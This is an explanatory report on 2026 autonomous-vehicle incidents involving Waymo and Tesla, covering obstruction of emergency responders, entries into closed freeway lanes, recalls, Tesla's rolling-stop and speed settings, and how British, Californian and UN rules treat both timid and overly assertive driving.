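In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. According to Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, a CNN investigation found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but have disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

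Delaying an ambulance or fire engine can lead to deaths without any collision, so this harm doesn't appear in Waymo's crash comparison. Human drivers also block emergency vehicles, and nobody has published a rate that would allow a comparison. But a human driver can usually respond to a shout or a wave, while someone may have to get into an empty car to move it.

Waymos also hold up ordinary traffic. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of them for 50 minutes. The queue of 23 cars behind a van on Brannan Street formed almost a year after Ludwick said Waymos could go round such obstructions.

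### Cars that pressed on

The other half of the 2026 record involves cars that kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. The most persistent problem was driving into closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in spring 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a work zone with police behind it. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and its June recall covered more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Waymo later resumed the rides, and its cars entered closed lanes again.

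| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes; one of its cars tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public |
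| By 18 November | Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering its fleet of 4,488 cars |

The traffic break took place on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers were holding traffic behind their cars while debris was cleared from the road. Potter writes that the Waymo approached the line of stopped vehicles and tried to get around it. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap to block it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. It eventually stopped trying to pass and waited with the other vehicles.

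In its order, the DMV cited this attempt and three cars that had entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, while the recall documents list three cars on 9 November. If these were separate events, the cars on 9 November drove into closed lanes after Waymo had updated its software.

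The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and as of late November it was still working on a permanent fix.

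The other November recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped, so the car probably set off when it could no longer see the signal, which a human driver would have remembered. Waymo finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

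School buses are a third case. US drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. Waymo issued a software fix in November 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

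### Whether the assertive style was to blame

There is only weak evidence that the more assertive software caused these incidents. Wilkins quotes the recall notice as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. A car that doesn't recognise a closure will drive into it whatever its driving style. Style could still matter when the software is unsure whether a lane is closed, because a cautious car would slow down or stay out.

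The traffic break is the case most likely to reflect an assertive driving style. Waymo's managers want a car behind a stopped delivery truck to find an opening and edge towards it. On I-280 the same behaviour was wrong because patrol cars were holding the traffic on purpose. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on and stayed behind them. He argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

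A single setting for assertiveness can't fix both kinds of error. A more patient car would have stayed behind the patrol cars, but it would also stay behind the delivery truck. As with false alarms, better recognition reduces both kinds of error, because a car that can distinguish a police line from a badly parked truck can wait for one and pass the other. Expansion makes this harder. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), cars in 15 US cities keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for.

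### Tesla's rolling stops and speed settings

Tesla deliberately wrote one form of rule-breaking into its software. In late 2021, drivers testing its supervised "Full Self-Driving" system could choose between three driving styles, "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". Tesla told them that in the assertive style the car might perform rolling stops, passing a stop sign slowly without halting.

According to the recall report that Tesla filed with NHTSA in early 2022, the car could roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph, but only at junctions where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be good, and the car must have detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but after meeting NHTSA officials it recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update.

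There is a reasonable case for such a feature. At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 metres. Many human drivers also roll through stops, including one San Franciscan who told Bindley that she dislikes being behind a Waymo that stops when nobody is around. But she didn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk. The safeguard works only if the car has detected everyone nearby, and a full stop gives it more time to find someone it missed. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely, although Bindley heard a second-hand report of one that didn't.

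In October 2025 Tesla added a setting called "Mad Max", which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than "Hurry", the next setting down. NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information, and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

In a Tesla robotaxi, no passenger has that responsibility. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and links to three videos. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries, and it has not confirmed the allegation or decided whether to grant the petition. Even if the videos are accurate, three of them could not show how often the cars speed.

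### When a passenger's hurry puts others at risk

Suppose a robotaxi passenger in a hurry could make the car drive through a 300-metre school zone at 35 mph instead of 25. Only the passenger would benefit, by saving less than 8 seconds, while children near the road would bear nearly all the risk. If a child ran out 20 metres ahead, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² would stop from 25 mph with more than 5 metres to spare, but from 35 mph it would hit the child at about 19 mph.

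A passenger's wish for more assertive driving should count when it affects comfort or causes others a small delay, but not when it makes a collision with someone outside the car noticeably more likely, since that person has no say in the choice. The main downside of firmer acceleration on an empty road is the passenger's own discomfort. Taking the next reasonable gap may make another driver lift off the accelerator briefly, which people accept from each other every day, and it may save time for everyone waiting behind.

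Human drivers already impose such risks when they are late, but they can lose their licence or go to prison for the harm they cause. A robotaxi passenger who presses a button for more assertive driving does not face those penalties. Also, a risk that seems negligible on one trip can lead to an injury when thousands of cars take it.

A passenger who chooses the gentlest setting on a fast road can also inconvenience other drivers, who may line up behind the car and look for a chance to overtake. The range of settings should therefore have a limit at the slow end too.

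### What the law expects

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Careful and competent driving also means not being timid. British driving examiners mark undue hesitation as a fault, and guidance for prosecutors lists unnecessarily slow driving and braking without good cause as examples of inconsiderate driving.

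A car that rarely crashes but constantly obstructs traffic might still pass the safety comparison. However, the Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to drive legally, which it defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Needless braking that would be an offence for a human driver could therefore count against the vehicle. The requirement also makes it hard to defend software that routinely breaks traffic rules.

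California has rules against driving too timidly and too assertively. Its Vehicle Code forbids driving so slowly that a car impedes normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety or required by law. The DMV's 2018 regulations for driverless deployment require manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the code, except when breaking it makes people safer. That exception covers crossing a line to avoid a cyclist, but probably not passing a delivery truck to save time, unless the company can show that waiting would be more dangerous.

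Enforcement against driverless cars has improved somewhat. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. The law also lets emergency officials order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must pass on the order within two minutes. These orders address one cause of blocked fire crews without requiring the car to interpret the scene, but they can't help until an official issues one.

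A car that stops for a shadow or waits indefinitely behind a parked van could also breach the UN rules approved in June 2026, which ban unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the British proposal for interpreting that ban, an ordinary wait for a safe gap would not be a breach.

British, Californian and UN rules do not specify how many seconds a car may wait before its caution becomes unreasonable. Limits on waiting are much harder to enforce than rules about red lights or closed lanes. A manufacturer that follows the law cautiously will therefore tend to let its cars wait too long, unless regulators also measure the delays those cars cause.
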